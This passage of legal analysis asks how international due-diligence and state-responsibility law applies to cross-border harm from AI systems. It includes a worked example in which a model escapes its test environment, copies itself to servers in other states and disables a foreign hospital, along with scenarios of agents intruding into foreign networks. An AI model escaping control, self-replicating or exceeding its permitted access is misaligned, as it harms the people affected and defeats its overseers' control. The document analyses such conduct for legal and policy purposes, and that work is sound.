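The Commission's explanation is stricter than that purpose requires. Under it, the harm must result from a physical quality of the activity itself. Stockpiling weapons qualifies because they might explode by accident, but the possibility that someone will later fire them in a war does not count because it does not follow from their physical nature.

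An AI system that copies tax records almost certainly falls outside the articles. The victims may suffer harm, but not through a physical effect that crosses the border. A system that opens the gates of a foreign dam is harder to classify. The flood is physical, and it does the kind of damage the Commission had in mind. But it results from the content of the instructions the model sends, not from the physical quality of running a model, which mostly uses electricity and produces heat.

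The injured state could argue from the rule's purpose. The Commission wanted to exclude economic policy, and a flood started by a computer command is nothing like a change in interest rates. A court could accept this argument, but it would be extending the text. The state could also argue that such commands travel as electrical signals, but this argument is weaker because it would also cover bank transfers.

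The articles apply more easily when a company puts an AI system in charge of something that was already dangerous. They cover a chemical plant on a border river whether a person or an AI system operates its valves. The Commission gives "large-scale employment of new technology in an existing activity" as an example of a major change that needs fresh authorisation. If a government let the plant's owner give an AI agent control of the valves without requiring a new assessment, the affected neighbouring state could object without having to argue that software is a hazardous activity.

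The articles cover only physical consequences, though customary law need not have the same limit. But an injured state whose data has leaked cannot invoke the articles' full procedure of authorisation, assessment and notification simply by calling AI hazardous.

### Pulp mills, seabed mining and the climate

International judges have since said more about what it means to supervise private companies with due diligence.

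In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two foreign-owned mills on the river between them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice treated the principle of prevention as customary law that originates in the due diligence a state owes in its territory. A state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities there from causing significant damage to another state's environment. It must adopt suitable rules and show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including by monitoring private operators. General international law also requires an environmental impact assessment before the start of any industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border, though each state decides what the assessment contains.

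The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by authorising the mills before giving the two countries' joint river commission the information that a treaty required. It rejected the pollution claim because Argentina had not proved that the mill then operating had harmed the river. The Court considered its declaration of the procedural breach sufficient satisfaction and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill.

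The same could easily happen in an AI case. The injured state may find it easy to prove that the host government never asked for a risk assessment, but very hard to prove that its neglect caused the harm. However, Uruguay's procedural duties came mainly from a treaty, and no treaty sets up a joint commission for frontier models.

The 2011 seabed opinion concerned companies that mine the deep ocean floor outside any country's territory. Each company needs a state to sponsor it. Nauru, a small Pacific island state, wanted to sponsor one but feared ruinous liability if something went wrong. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the company obey the rules, but does not have to guarantee the company's compliance. The standard is stricter for riskier activities, and measures that were once sufficient may become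 inadequate as knowledge improves.

A sponsoring state pays only if it failed in its own duties and that failure is linked to the damage. If the state met those duties and the company cannot pay in full, the victim may not be fully compensated. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that a trust fund might fill it.

The Chamber held that poor sponsoring states generally have the same responsibilities as rich ones, because companies would otherwise set up in states "of convenience" with weak rules. It made some allowance for a state's capability in applying precaution. Governments could face the same problem with AI if a small country with cheap power attracted companies that wanted to avoid inspections. Having few inspectors would do little to excuse that country under the Chamber's reasoning, but rather more under the Commission's prevention articles.

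In a July 2025 advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly, the International Court of Justice said that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the climate. It said that the standard of due diligence is stringent because the threat is so serious, and that more is required of states with greater capabilities. What a state must do also depends on the available science and any relevant international standards.

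The Court said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, or by licensing fossil fuel exploration and subsidising the industry. It explained that the injured state does not have to attribute the companies' emissions to the government, because the wrong is the government's own failure to exercise regulatory due diligence. Australia could try to make a similar claim about the Medicare intrusion.

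The Court kept the rule from the Bosnian Genocide case that compensation requires a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, though it thought the test flexible enough for climate damage. The opinion is not binding, but it is strong evidence of customary international law.

An injured state could use all three decisions to argue about how much care the host state owes. They are weaker support for the claim that the host state owes any care at all, since the judges were discussing rivers, the sea and the atmosphere. A government can accept the decisions on pollution and still deny that the same duty protects a foreign database.

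### An obligation to regulate catastrophic AI risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that states already have a duty that covers AI directly and requires them to regulate it because it might destroy humanity.

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, but Druzin and colleagues say that experts generally agree it is not zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. They then apply the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues regard this as a general principle of international law that has spread from the environment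 to public health and dangerous technology.

The right to life requires states to protect people against threats from private parties as well as from officials. In the last step of their argument, Druzin and colleagues interpret that duty as including precaution. Human rights law also has a practical advantage, because its courts and committees already hear complaints, while most other international tribunals can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented to that kind of dispute.

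**The status of precaution** is the least secure part of this, and the article's own footnotes contain much of the contrary authority. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The scholar Arie Trouwborst restricts it to the environment. In support of customary status, the seabed chamber saw "a trend towards" making precaution customary, and the law of the sea tribunal said in 2024 that states must apply it to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. But both were dealing with the sea, and the chamber identified only a trend.

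Even if the principle applies, it may only permit states to regulate, not require them to. The international lawyer James Crawford read it as implying that regulation can be justified while a risk remains uncertain. On that reading, it would help a government defend strict AI laws against a trading partner's complaint, but a government that passed no such laws would not be in breach of it.

Druzin and colleagues would go further and make developers prove that their systems are safe before selling them. The party creating the danger often holds the information about it, which is a good reason for such a rule and one they take from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case about nuclear tests. But they accept that shifting the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. In Pulp Mills the Court said that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the treaty but did not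 reverse the burden of proof.

Critics such as John McGinnis object that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks speculative, so regulation now would do more harm than good. Druzin and colleagues reply that a measure is cost-effective if it reaches its goal at low cost, so nobody has to weigh the goal against all of AI's benefits. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Their reply is a reasonable answer to McGinnis on policy, but it does not show that states have accepted a legal obligation.

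**The right to life** is a firmer basis for state duties over AI than the precautionary principle, and the argument for those duties might be stronger without that principle. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, says that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life. It adds that a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies. An AI regulator could therefore be at fault before a disaster. Under the Bosnian Genocide judgment, by contrast, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens. The Committee's general comments carry weight but do not bind states.

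The individual cases support the argument less well than Druzin and colleagues suggest. They cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the Committee found no violation of the right to life and upheld the complaint only on other rights. In a European case about a Turkish rubbish tip, where a methane explosion killed 39 people, the danger was well understood because experts had warned the authorities about it. These cases would help more against a government that ignored tests showing that a particular model could attack hospitals than against one that doubted a general theory about superintelligence.

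**The reach of human rights law abroad** is unclear, which is a further difficulty for an injured state. In a 2017 opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on their territory. Druzin and colleagues rely on that opinion and conclude that the principle "clearly" extends to AI. In 2024, however, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries over climate change. It held that a state's control over emissions at home did not bring everyone those emissions harmed abroad within its jurisdiction. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not apply outside its territory.

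An extinction risk partly avoids this objection, because a state's own population would die too. The United States would owe the duty to people in Ohio even if it owed none to people in Sydney. But an injured state needs a duty that protects its own people, and it will probably complain of much smaller harms, such as a research model reading its health statistics. An argument about human extinction does not easily establish a duty to prevent those harms.

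**How much regulation would be enough** remains open. Druzin and colleagues say that a state must keep assessing the risks and have laws on licensing, security and supervision, but they leave the form of AI regulation to later work. The European Court gives governments some freedom to choose how they protect life, so a host state could cite almost any AI law as its chosen method.

The cases on private industry suggest a few limits to that defence. A government would have trouble showing due diligence if it had no power to demand information about a dangerous test or to stop it, or if it had a good law but didn't enforce it. Beyond this minimum, a court would struggle to say how many inspectors a state needed, because states have not agreed on standards for containing a model.

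### Compensation without proof of fault

Accidents can happen even when a government regulates well. The International Law Commission accepted this in a later set of principles, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006). Under these principles, states should make sure victims receive prompt and adequate compensation, normally by making the operator liable without proof of fault and requiring it to carry insurance. Industry funds could cover part of the remainder, and if the money still ran out, the state should make sure more was available. On compensation, the principles use "should" rather than "shall". The Commission also gave them the same scope as the prevention articles, so the difficulty over physical consequences applies here too.

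*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines whether similar arrangements could work for cross-border AI harm. Victims struggle to prove fault when the system is opaque and several companies contributed to it. Strict liability would remove that burden, and a pooled fund could pay when no single company can.

Nuclear power offers the most developed model. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, as states later amended it, the reactor's operator is liable without proof of fault. Its private insurance provides at least €700 million, the country concerned at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. Victims claim only against the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, a rule lawyers call channelling. Unlike in space law, the operator is liable and the state helps fund the compensation.

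Tran also considers the no-fault scheme that international organisations set up for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines. People in countries with weak courts or no insurance market could receive compensation without suing a foreign manufacturer. A similar scheme would help someone whose local hospital had stopped working because of an AI model on another continent.

Tran concedes many obstacles. States would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. High minimum levels of insurance could shut out poorer countries, but letting each country set its own minimum would leave victims with very different protection. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of reliable information, may take decades to appear and have no obvious responsible party. Strict liability could also discourage useful work if companies had to pay for failures they could not have prevented.

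A separate objection to public funding is that a state guarantee could leave taxpayers with AI companies' losses while shareholders kept the gains. It might also make the companies less careful. Governments supported vaccine compensation because vaccination protected everyone, but most AI companies work for profit. Tran finds the case for public funding stronger where the government took part in the risky activity or benefited directly from it.

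The hardest design problem may be deciding whom to hold liable. A nuclear reactor has one operator with a lot of capital. With AI, one company may train a model, a second may adapt it, and a third may use it in a product, and the third may be a start-up that could never pay for a large accident. Tran thinks choosing one of them may be nearly infeasible. That seems too pessimistic for the cases that matter most here, in which a model escapes from its developer's own test, because the same company trained the model, ran it and chose the safeguards. States could begin with liability rules for such tests and address longer supply chains later.

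A fund would also solve a problem with due diligence, because an injured state could receive payment without proving that a missing inspection would have prevented the intrusion. But it would not obtain a finding that the host state had done wrong, and some governments would care about that finding more than the money.

Tran does not propose a particular institution, mainly because the politics are unfavourable. The United States and China are competing over AI, and each may fear that a common scheme would slow its own companies or expose their secrets. The countries that would have to contribute most also have the most to lose by joining. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the main nuclear liability conventions when Chernobyl exploded, and a fund for AI would be of little use if the states with the largest AI companies stayed out.

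## 2013 to 2026: whether the duty to prevent covers harm done through computer networks

Almost every government that has spoken on the subject agrees that a responsible state would stop people on its territory from attacking other countries' computers, but governments disagree about whether international law requires it. The disagreement matters for escaped AI systems because most of the harm they could do abroad would go through computer networks.

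### The UN norm

Much of the argument concerns one sentence that government experts negotiated at the UN. UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), a compilation by the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces the successive versions. In 2013 the experts wrote that states should seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for "unlawful use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies). In 2015 a new group reworded the sentence and adopted it in a list of voluntary norms. Under the new wording, a state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs".

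Experts from 25 states, including the United States, China and Russia, explained this norm in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021). A state that knows of such an act, or is notified of one in good faith by another state, should take reasonable steps to detect, investigate and address it. The norm applies both to acts that start on the state's territory and to acts that only pass through it. The state is not expected to monitor all network activity. The affected state should notify the state the activity comes from, which should acknowledge the message but does not have to agree with it.

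The experts called the norm voluntary and non-binding. A state that ignores it has behaved badly, but an injured state can claim compensation only under a binding rule.

### The rules in the Tallinn Manual

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reflects its experts' unanimous view that a binding rule already existed, according to *Due diligence*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE. Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations.

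A state breaches the duty only if it knew or should have known of the operation. Norway's national position is that a state is more likely to be expected to know of an attack that used well-known, easily detected malware than of one that used something sophisticated and new. An AI system that floods a foreign server from one data centre would similarly be easier to notice than one that sends a few ordinary-looking queries.

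Serious adverse consequences need not be physical. The Czech Republic mentions harm to hospitals, for instance, while Denmark excludes inconveniences and minor disruptions. The Medicare intrusion would probably not qualify as serious, since Australia's deputy prime minister played down how sensitive the files were.

The experts rejected any general duty to prevent future operations or monitor networks. The rule is therefore much narrower than the International Law Commission's articles on dangerous industry, which require a government to assess and authorise a risky activity before it starts. An AI system can finish an intrusion in minutes, so if officials hear about it weeks later, there may be nothing left to stop.

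Some states would require more. Austria says a government must have a minimum of technical capacity beforehand and must at least inform the injured state. Costa Rica's examples of diligence include cybercrime laws and an emergency response team. Ireland accepts a duty to take precautions where a state knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction "intend" to carry out harmful cyber activities. Ireland gives this only as an example, so the duty could also cover a model that escapes from a company's test, even though the company did not intend any harmful activity.

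### States that accept a binding duty and states that doubt it

CCDCOE counts Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland among the states that treat the duty to prevent as binding. Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland, Romania and the African Union take the same view in positions that CCDCOE reproduces, as does Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025).

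They argue mainly that the duty comes with sovereignty. A state has the exclusive right to control what happens on its territory, so other states have to rely on it to act. Estonia adds that injured states would otherwise be defenceless. Japan and Norway also value the duty because it allows a claim against the territorial state when nobody can prove who was behind an attack.

Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States are not convinced that the duty to prevent covers harm done through computer networks. Canada is still studying the question, and Singapore has asked for more clarity. The United Kingdom argues that states would not have called the norm non-binding if their practice already supported a customary rule. Kenny (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, and also argues that due diligence always belongs to a specific primary rule and cannot by itself create obligations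 for every area of activity.

Neither argument is decisive. Canada, though undecided, points out that agreeing on a voluntary norm does not rule out a binding rule on the same subject, and the UN experts wrote that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". Kenny's point about primary rules has more support. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings 2026) reports that scholars increasingly see due diligence as a standard of conduct attached to another obligation. But the duty in the Corfu Channel case can be that other obligation. The dispute is then about whether a general rule on territory covers computer networks automatically, or whether states must first show by their practice that it does.

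Israel has a more practical objection, reproduced in the Cyber Policy Portal. Due diligence developed largely in environmental law, where the state usually controls or at least oversees the harmful activity, as when it regulates a polluting power plant. Cyberspace, by contrast, is mostly private and decentralised, and national emergency teams cooperate voluntarily.

This is a reasonable objection to holding a government responsible for anonymous hackers, but AI companies are much more like the power plant. They have addresses, managers and large computing bills. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes an American export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which in effect disabled them for all customers. A government that can do that would struggle to argue that it has no control over the industry. It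 has less control over a copy of a model that someone is running secretly.

The American position is especially important because so many leading AI companies are American. In 2021 the United States said it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence was a general obligation. But it added that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". It did not explain the basis for this "must", so American lawyers could argue that the sentence was only a statement of policy, though an injured state would still quote it.

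New Zealand has moved in a similar direction. In *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade remains doubtful about a binding duty and says that any such duty should require actual knowledge. But it expects a state that receives a credible notification to respond appropriately, within its capacity. States that accept a binding duty and states that doubt it therefore expect much the same behaviour once a government is told of an attack. They differ more about what the government owed before then, and about whether an injured state has a legal claim if the government does nothing.

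Australia's own published position could weaken any claim it made over the Medicare intrusion. Its position is that a state "should" take reasonable steps if it is aware of an internationally wrongful act and able to end it. The United States could reply that "should" is weak, that Australia does not mention what a state ought to have known, and that no state committed a wrongful act. Australia could answer with an earlier, broader sentence in the same statement, that states must ensure that activities on their territory are not used to harm others.

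Counting published positions will not settle whether the duty is binding in cyberspace. By mid-2025, only 32 countries, the African Union and the European Union had published a position on international law in cyberspace, according to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in the Cyberspace*. The view that the duty is binding has broad support because the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, holds it, but the states that doubt it include several of those with the most advanced cyber capabilities.

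The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025, with Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur. According to UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), states still disagree about the duty's legal status in cyberspace, the conduct it requires, the knowledge a state must have and the level of harm required. Ridings's first report, from 2026, is mainly preparatory, so an injured state is unlikely to get an answer from the Commission soon.

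### A wrongful act with no state behind it

The change of wording between 2013 and 2015 makes the norm harder to apply to escaped AI systems. Under Article 2 of the ILC Articles, an act is internationally wrongful only if it is attributable to a state. If a private company's model breaks into a foreign network without anyone's instructions, there may be no internationally wrongful act for the host state to allow, and the 2015 norm, read literally, would not apply.

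Private hackers cause the same difficulty, but they usually commit a crime, so the 2013 phrase "unlawful use" could cover them through ordinary criminal law. Even that older wording might not cover an escaped system, because computer crimes often require intent and there may be no person who intended the intrusion.

The literal reading fits badly with the rest of the 2015 report. Its experts wrote that states must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts, and should also seek to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory "to commit such acts". Since the experts had already dealt with proxies, they presumably used "non-state actors" to mean private parties acting for themselves. They must have thought such parties could commit internationally wrongful acts, even if this is technically inaccurate.

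The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* avoids the problem by applying a test of whether a private operation would have been unlawful if the host state had carried it out. The test covers an escaped system that disables a foreign hospital, at least for the many states that treat such damage as a violation of sovereignty. It is much less clear whether the test covers a system that only reads files, because states disagree about when they may enter each other's networks.

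*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes three groups of states. France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access by a state as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western states, like the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, find a violation only if there is physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, while the United States has avoided taking a clear position. If an American agency had done what OpenAI's model did to the Australian portal, it would have acted unlawfully on the French view, probably lawfully on the usual Western view, and almost certainly lawfully on the British one.

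This test also requires a decision about what the imaginary state was thinking. A model that stumbles into an election system during a research task did not mean to coerce anyone. New Zealand treats coercive intention as a critical element of unlawful intervention, so it matters whether one imagines the host state doing the same thing by accident or on purpose. (Whether a violation of sovereignty needs intent is a separate dispute.)

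Another solution is to use the wording of the Corfu Channel judgment, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", as Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands do. The Dutch government says expressly that it does not matter whether a state or a non-state actor carries out the activity. The judgment strongly supports this view, because the International Court of Justice never found out who had laid the mines and so cannot have based Albania's responsibility on another state's wrongful act. An injured state would still have to say which of its rights the AI system infringed, and if the system only copied data, the answer depends on the dispute about sovereignty.

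On the widest reading, the duty depends only on harm. Costa Rica recognises a separate duty to prevent significant harm across borders, including non-physical harm, whether or not the activity that causes it is lawful. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, likewise bases the duty on the risk of significant cyber harm and criticises the terminology of the UN reports. China also uses broad wording, saying that no state shall knowingly allow its territory to be used for ICT activities that "undermine national security or interests". On a harm-based reading, it makes no difference that no state is directing an escaped system. The injured state instead has to show that the harm was significant, which would be easy for cancelled hospital operations and difficult for non-public statistics about medicines.

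The literal reading is therefore the hardest to defend, and an injured state with serious damage has several ways to avoid it. One that has lost only the confidentiality of some files is in a much weaker position, because it needs a host state or a court that accepts the strict French and African view of sovereignty and does not also require serious consequences.

The word "malicious" poses a smaller difficulty. Canada and Estonia use it to describe the activity a state should stop, and the UN norm on requests for help with attacks on critical infrastructure also uses it. A host government might refuse to help a hospital on the ground that a research model looking for statistics has no malice. That would be a poor reason, and the American phrase "harmful activity" avoids the argument.

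### Which state is the host

Most national positions start from territory, but they differ on what connects a state to an attack. The Dutch position covers activity by people on the state's territory and the use of networks there by someone anywhere. Norway agrees about remote use. A state can therefore owe the duty because a copy of a model is on a rented server in its territory, even if the developer has never had an office there.

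The state where the test ran is usually best placed to prevent an escape, because the servers and often the engineers are there. If the system escapes and all the harm then comes from servers abroad, a government that accepts only a duty to end activity on its own territory may say that it has nothing left to end.

The duty to prevent easily covers the company's home state if the engineers work there too. If the company only has its registered seat there, the injured state needs a version of the duty that extends beyond territory. Ireland's version includes operations by "persons within its jurisdiction" and Italy's refers to activities under a state's jurisdiction, while Thailand's refers to activities emanating from a state's territory. Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, noted in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) that Ridings's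 report largely did not address whether due diligence is fundamentally about territory or about a state's conduct more broadly.

A transit state, which harmful traffic only passes through, has the weakest connection to the harm. The UN experts, the African Union, Australia and Costa Rica include activity that passes through a state, while Austria and the United States mention only activity emanating from it. The difference is small in practice because a transit state can be at fault only if it knew or should have known of the attack and could have done something useful about it. It rarely knows what the traffic contains, and if it blocks one route, the traffic will often take another.

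Under each of these positions, more than one state can be a host, and each state's duties depend on what it knows and controls.

### A worked example with states A, B, C and D

Suppose a company in state A trains and tests a model there. On 1 March the model leaves its test environment and copies itself to rented servers in B and C. The copy in C gets into a hospital network in D, and surgeons have to cancel operations. The copy in B sends instructions to the one in C, and some of the traffic passes through E. The company notices on 3 March and tells A's regulator on 5 March. D traces the attack to C and notifies it on 6 March. C finds the connection to B and passes on a warning on 8 March. Suppose also that all these states accept a binding duty to prevent such harm.

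**State C**'s position is the simplest, because the attack on the hospital comes directly from its territory. Its duty begins on 6 March, or earlier if officials should have noticed sooner. It can order the hosting company to save the logs and a copy of the system, and then disconnect the server. If C's law gives officials no power to do this, that will probably not excuse it, since the Alabama arbitrators rejected a similar excuse from Britain.

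**State A** learns of the escape on 5 March, before any other government. D might argue for an earlier date if A's evaluators had watched the model get out of a test in February, but on the narrower positions, knowing about that weakness would not be enough. From 5 March, A can make the company explain how the model spreads, cancel any company passwords it is using, and give other governments the technical details they need to recognise copies. A cannot send its police to seize the servers in B and C.

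State A might object that nothing harmful is leaving its territory any more. This argument is serious on a strictly territorial view but much weaker on the Italian view, because A still has jurisdiction over the company and the company can still help to end the attack.

**State B** has to act from 8 March, when it receives the warning. The copy there is directing the attack, even though it never touches the hospital itself, so the attack uses B's territory. B can have the account suspended, ideally just as C disconnects its server, so that neither copy has time to move. If the copy in B were dormant, B's duty to act would be less clear. Canada expects states to stop activity that is under way or imminent, and D could argue that a dormant copy of a system that has just disabled a hospital is an imminent danger.

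State E probably has no duty to act until someone tells it which traffic to look for. It might then block an address or preserve records, but if those steps were impractical, it would meet its duty without taking them.

D should notify A as well as C, even though the attack comes from C. A letter would take little effort, and A could not later claim that it had not known about the hospital. The letter would matter even more if A took the American position, because the United States accepts that a state must do something once it has been notified.

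### Oversight of computing providers

In the example, the companies that rent out the servers in B and C could probably act sooner than either government. *From Compute to Coercion* (Luo, 2026) proposes that states carry out their due diligence partly by regulating such companies. Cloud and computing providers can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access, and the state would meet its own duty under international law by requiring them to do so. Luo does not claim that the providers owe such a duty themselves.

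The requirements would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, what the provider knows, how much control it has over the infrastructure and the customer, and what it can reasonably do. They could include checking customers' identities, preserving records, reporting defined kinds of high-risk activity, and suspending particular customers or tasks.

Luo is mainly concerned with AI-enabled influence, surveillance and cyber operations that put pressure on another state without amounting to force. An escaped system raises somewhat different problems. Identity checks might stop it from renting a server under an invented name, but not from using its developer's account. They would also do little where the developer owns the data centre, since it would be both provider and customer. Records and rapid suspension would be more useful in such cases, because B and C could find the copies faster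 and D would have better evidence afterwards.

Reporting rules would also help officials learn about some escapes in time to act. A state does not have to watch all its networks, but it could require providers to report events such as a model copying itself to an unapproved server.

Luo's proposal applies only where a due diligence obligation already exists, so it would not persuade a government that denies having one. It could still influence what courts expect from governments that accept the duty. Austria measures diligence by what an average "good government" would do, and says the standard may change with technology. If many states required customer checks and emergency shutdown powers from their computing providers, a state with a large data-centre industry and no such rules would find it harder to show it had taken reasonable care.

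## 2017 to 2026: AI systems run by a state or on its behalf

A government that runs an AI system itself cannot argue that a private company did the harm. It may still argue that no official intended, ordered or foresaw the harmful act, and that the act is therefore not attributable to the state.

Lawyers first debated this question over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets once a person has switched them on. A UN group of government experts has discussed them since 2017. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska, 2022) reports that the group produced eleven guiding principles in 2019 but could not agree on a definition, and that in 2022 it stressed that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act involving these weapons. That left open when something a weapon does on its own counts as the state's act.

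### Attribution of a machine's unplanned act

On the main view, the machine is a means that people use, and legal responsibility depends on their conduct. Boutin starts from the point that state responsibility always requires a human act or omission, so an injured state has to find one behind the harm. The relevant conduct is often that of someone other than the operator. For example, an air-defence system in automatic mode fires so quickly that an operator with an abort button has little time to use it and a poor idea of what is happening. The relevant conduct is then the decision to deploy the system and to set the limits within which it can fire.

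Boutin applies much the same reasoning to software that only recommends targets. If the software processes more data than the operator could check, the operator tends to accept whatever it recommends, and the approval becomes a formality. The state's responsibility can then be based on the decision of the officials who chose to adopt the system, which is an act of the state because those officials are state organs.

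The same reasoning extends easily to other government work. If a tax authority used an AI agent to look for undeclared income and the agent broke into a foreign bank's records, the injured state could point to the official who gave the agent an open internet connection, even if nobody at the authority was watching at the time.

Pacholska reaches the same conclusion with a wartime example. A military base has an automatic defence system that detects approaching armed people. One night, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee a nearby attack and walk towards the base, and the system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human confirmation. The second killing is still attributable to the state, because the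 commander decided to use a system that could do this.

Pacholska worries that if the state's responsibility depends on the commander having broken the law, the commander could face military justice for using a machine there was every reason to trust. The system may have passed its legal review, and the commander may have used it in exactly the conditions for which engineers had tested it. Pacholska therefore proposes treating fully autonomous weapons, meaning ones that can change their own rules of operation, as agents of the state, and attributing their conduct to the state as if they were its organs. The proposal draws on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined a UN agent broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts.

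Pacholska presents this as a proposal for new law, and it would give machines neither rights nor blame. But the 1949 definition refers to a "person", and stretching it to cover objects is a bigger step than Pacholska acknowledges. The unfairness may also be smaller than it looks, since a court can hold a state responsible without deciding whether any official deserves punishment. Boutin considered a similar argument, that a very advanced system could act on the state's instructions under Article 8 of the ILC Articles, but was reluctant to adopt it because it implies that machines are independent agents. The proposal is attractive in practice because a foreign government would not have to find out which human decision went wrong, something usually only the other state knows.

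A more basic doubt is whether a system's actions can be attributed to a state once nobody controls the system. Jaemin Lee argues that it would be problematic to hold an unknowing creator or owner responsible, and this applies to governments as well as companies. Pacholska cites J-G Castel and Matthew Castel, who argued in 2016 that a state could not be held responsible for fully autonomous machines unless it had direct and effective control over them. Boutin concedes that if future systems evolve beyond human control, their link to any human conduct could be "too vague and weak".

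Effective control seems the wrong test here, because the International Court of Justice developed it for private groups that a state supports. The test isn't applied to an army's own weapons, such as a shell that lands on the wrong side of a border.

Boutin and Pacholska disagree about how strong the link between human conduct and the breach must be. Boutin thinks the conduct must at least have helped to cause the breach, while Pacholska thinks attribution depends only on legal rules and needs no proof of causation. The International Law Commission also treated attribution as legal rather than causal, which favours Pacholska's view. But both views require a human decision to use the system, and there is nearly always such a decision when a government runs the system.

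Loss of control matters more to whether the state owes compensation than to whether the conduct was the state's. Suppose a ministry's agent copies itself to a foreign server, strangers retrain it, and a year later it shuts down a port. The ministry's decision to release the agent is still an act of the state, but it may not have caused the damage in the sense that compensation requires. A court can address causation while still recognizing that the ministry ran the agent.

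### Whether a breach of sovereignty requires intent

Once an act is attributed to a state, the injured state must show that the act breached an obligation. In *Two nodes of interaction* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem describes a state that uses an AI model to defend itself. Without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, the model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. This is a breach only if a state can violate the duty to respect sovereignty without intent or knowledge. The ILC Articles leave that question to the primary rule, in this case the duty itself.

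Following the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, van Benthem writes that a state can violate another's sovereignty either by infringing its territorial integrity or by interfering with or usurping its inherently governmental functions.

The better view is that a state can violate another state's territorial integrity without intending to. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state aircraft that damage or a storm forces into foreign airspace, and treats this as force majeure, which excuses conduct that would otherwise be wrongful. The state would not need an excuse if unintended entry were not a breach. Canada also complained that Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, had violated its sovereignty by crashing there, although nobody thought that the Soviet Union had intended the crash.

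One objection is that network traffic, unlike aircraft, takes routes that nobody chose, so a rule without any mental element might turn trivial accidents into international wrongs. Most Western states already avoid this by requiring damage, loss of functionality or interference with government, so they have little need to require intent as well. The objection is stronger against the French position that any unauthorised access is enough, because a single stray query by a ministry's research agent could then be a violation.

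The second kind of violation is less clear. Usurping a government's functions, for instance by conducting a police investigation on its territory, presumably requires someone to intend to exercise authority there. Interference seems not to require intent, since an agent that deletes a foreign electoral roll while looking for another file has still interfered with an election.

Some rules in the law of war do have a mental element. According to Pacholska, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission accepted in 2005 that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but found that the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct. In 2017 the UK High Court, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described the relevant rule as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Pacholska concludes that attacking civilians through an honest and reasonable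 mistake does not violate this rule, but admits that the support in practice is modest. Other scholars read the rule as purely objective. If Pacholska is right, the state whose sentries misjudged the villagers committed no breach, provided that it could not feasibly have done more to check. It would then not be responsible, even though everything its forces did was attributable to it.

If a rule requires intent or knowledge, a court would have to look for it in people, because the law attributes human conduct to the state. An official who knows that an agent breaks into outside systems in one in five runs and still starts it with an open network connection may have the necessary knowledge without wanting any particular intrusion.
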